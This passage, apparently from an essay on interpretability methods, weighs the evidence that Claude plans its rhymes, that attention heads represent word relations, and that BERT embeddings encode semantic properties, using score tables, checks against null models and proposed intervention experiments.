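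| Norms | Real properties | Ceiling | Shuffled properties | Ceiling when shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McRae | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| Buchanan | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| Binder | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.59 |

The McRae and Buchanan scores measure how well the predictor's ten best guesses match a word's properties, and the Binder score is a rank correlation. A score of 0.25 is close to the possible maximum of 0.27, but this doesn't show that an embedding contains all the properties. The maximum is low because the method can't recover most of the properties even from the full list.

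Abdelhalim and colleagues also say that shuffled properties score nearly as well as real ones. But in their own figures, the shuffled scores are less than half the real ones on all three sets, and completely random values score only 0.01. Because shuffled properties score above zero, comparing the real result with zero would exaggerate it, but the predictor may still have found something about meaning.

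Two further checks are weaker than they look. When the researchers replaced each word's category with a random one, so that a dog might no longer be an animal, the McRae score fell only from 0.25 to 0.23. They conclude that the method is insensitive to meaning, but we can't interpret the drop without knowing how many of the correct guesses were categories. If one in ten were, losing all of them would have lowered the score only to about 0.225. The predictor also did well on meaningless values based on the number of letters in words, but an embedding may carry information about a word's length, so these values are a poor stand-in for noise.

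Abdelhalim and colleagues conclude that both methods are better at producing convincing stories than explanations, and that successful prediction isn't evidence that a model encodes a property. The embedding account depends on the premise that a model knows whatever a predictor can recover from its embeddings. If that were true, BERT would also know the shuffled properties, at least in part.

### The verdicts

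| Test | Claude plans its rhymes | Attention heads represent relations between words | Embeddings contain knowledge of properties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim written as an argument | Definite features and position, but no rule for competing candidates | No weight specified at which a head represents a relation | Depends on the premise that whatever a predictor recovers, the model knows |
| Forbidden outcomes stated | Partly: labels came before the interventions, but poems without the features don't count against it | Not reported | Not reported |
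| Null model | Not reported, apart from trying other positions | Failed, though without figures | Real properties beat shuffled and random ones, by less than a comparison with zero suggests |
| Limits on the mapping | Researchers chose among 30 million features; strengths not reported | Not reported | Linear predictor or small network, with its size chosen on validation data |
| Rivals | Improvisation tested; late choice of the word ruled out only in selected examples | Mixing between positions could explain the pictures | Structure of the norms explains part of the score |
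| New predictions | 70 percent success with inserted words in 25 poems; forecasts from naturally active features not reported | Not reported | Predictions about the model's behaviour not reported |

### The missing tests that matter most

The planning claim most needs a further test on the poems in which Lindsey and colleagues found no planned words. Jacopin's replacement experiment could show why they found none, because it doesn't depend on finding features. Anthropic could replace the newline's activations in those poems with activations from a poem with a different rhyme. If the ending and the words leading up to it both change, Claude was planning and the substitute network failed to capture it. If only the ending changes, Claude had stored the rhyme but chose the word late. If neither changes, the newline wasn't the planning site in those poems, and Claude may have improvised.

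In the other half of the poems, the researchers could record the strongest candidate on the newline before Claude begins the line. They could then compare how often it matches the last word with how often a person guesses that word from the first line alone, since "rabbit" isn't hard to guess after a carrot and "grab it". The 25-poem experiment tested what Claude does with an inserted word, so it doesn't show how often Claude selects one by itself.

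A defender can reply that Lindsey and colleagues offer their cases as existence proofs. If suppressing "rabbit" in one poem changes both the ending and the words leading up to it, Claude planned in that poem, whatever failures there are elsewhere. This is a good defence of the claim that Claude sometimes plans its rhymes, but it doesn't show how often Claude does so or justify expecting it to plan in a poem nobody has examined.

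The semantic accounts most need a prediction about what the model will do, and neither method includes an intervention to test one. Researchers could alter the embedding of "dog" along the direction that the predictor uses for "has four legs", then check whether the model changes its answer about how many legs a dog has. They could repeat this with a direction learned from shuffled properties, which should not change the answer. For attention, they could switch off the head that links "Labradoodle" to "dog" and see whether the model still treats a Labradoodle as a dog, though other heads might compensate.

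A defender of the embedding method could say it was only meant to show which information is present, not whether the model uses it. The figures support that claim, since real properties are clearly easier to predict than shuffled ones. But the defender must then stop drawing conclusions from the embedding about what the model understands, and those conclusions were what interested people who wanted to explain its behaviour. Defenders of the attention method can't fall back on an equally well-supported claim until someone measures how often its pictures look structured when the input is scrambled.
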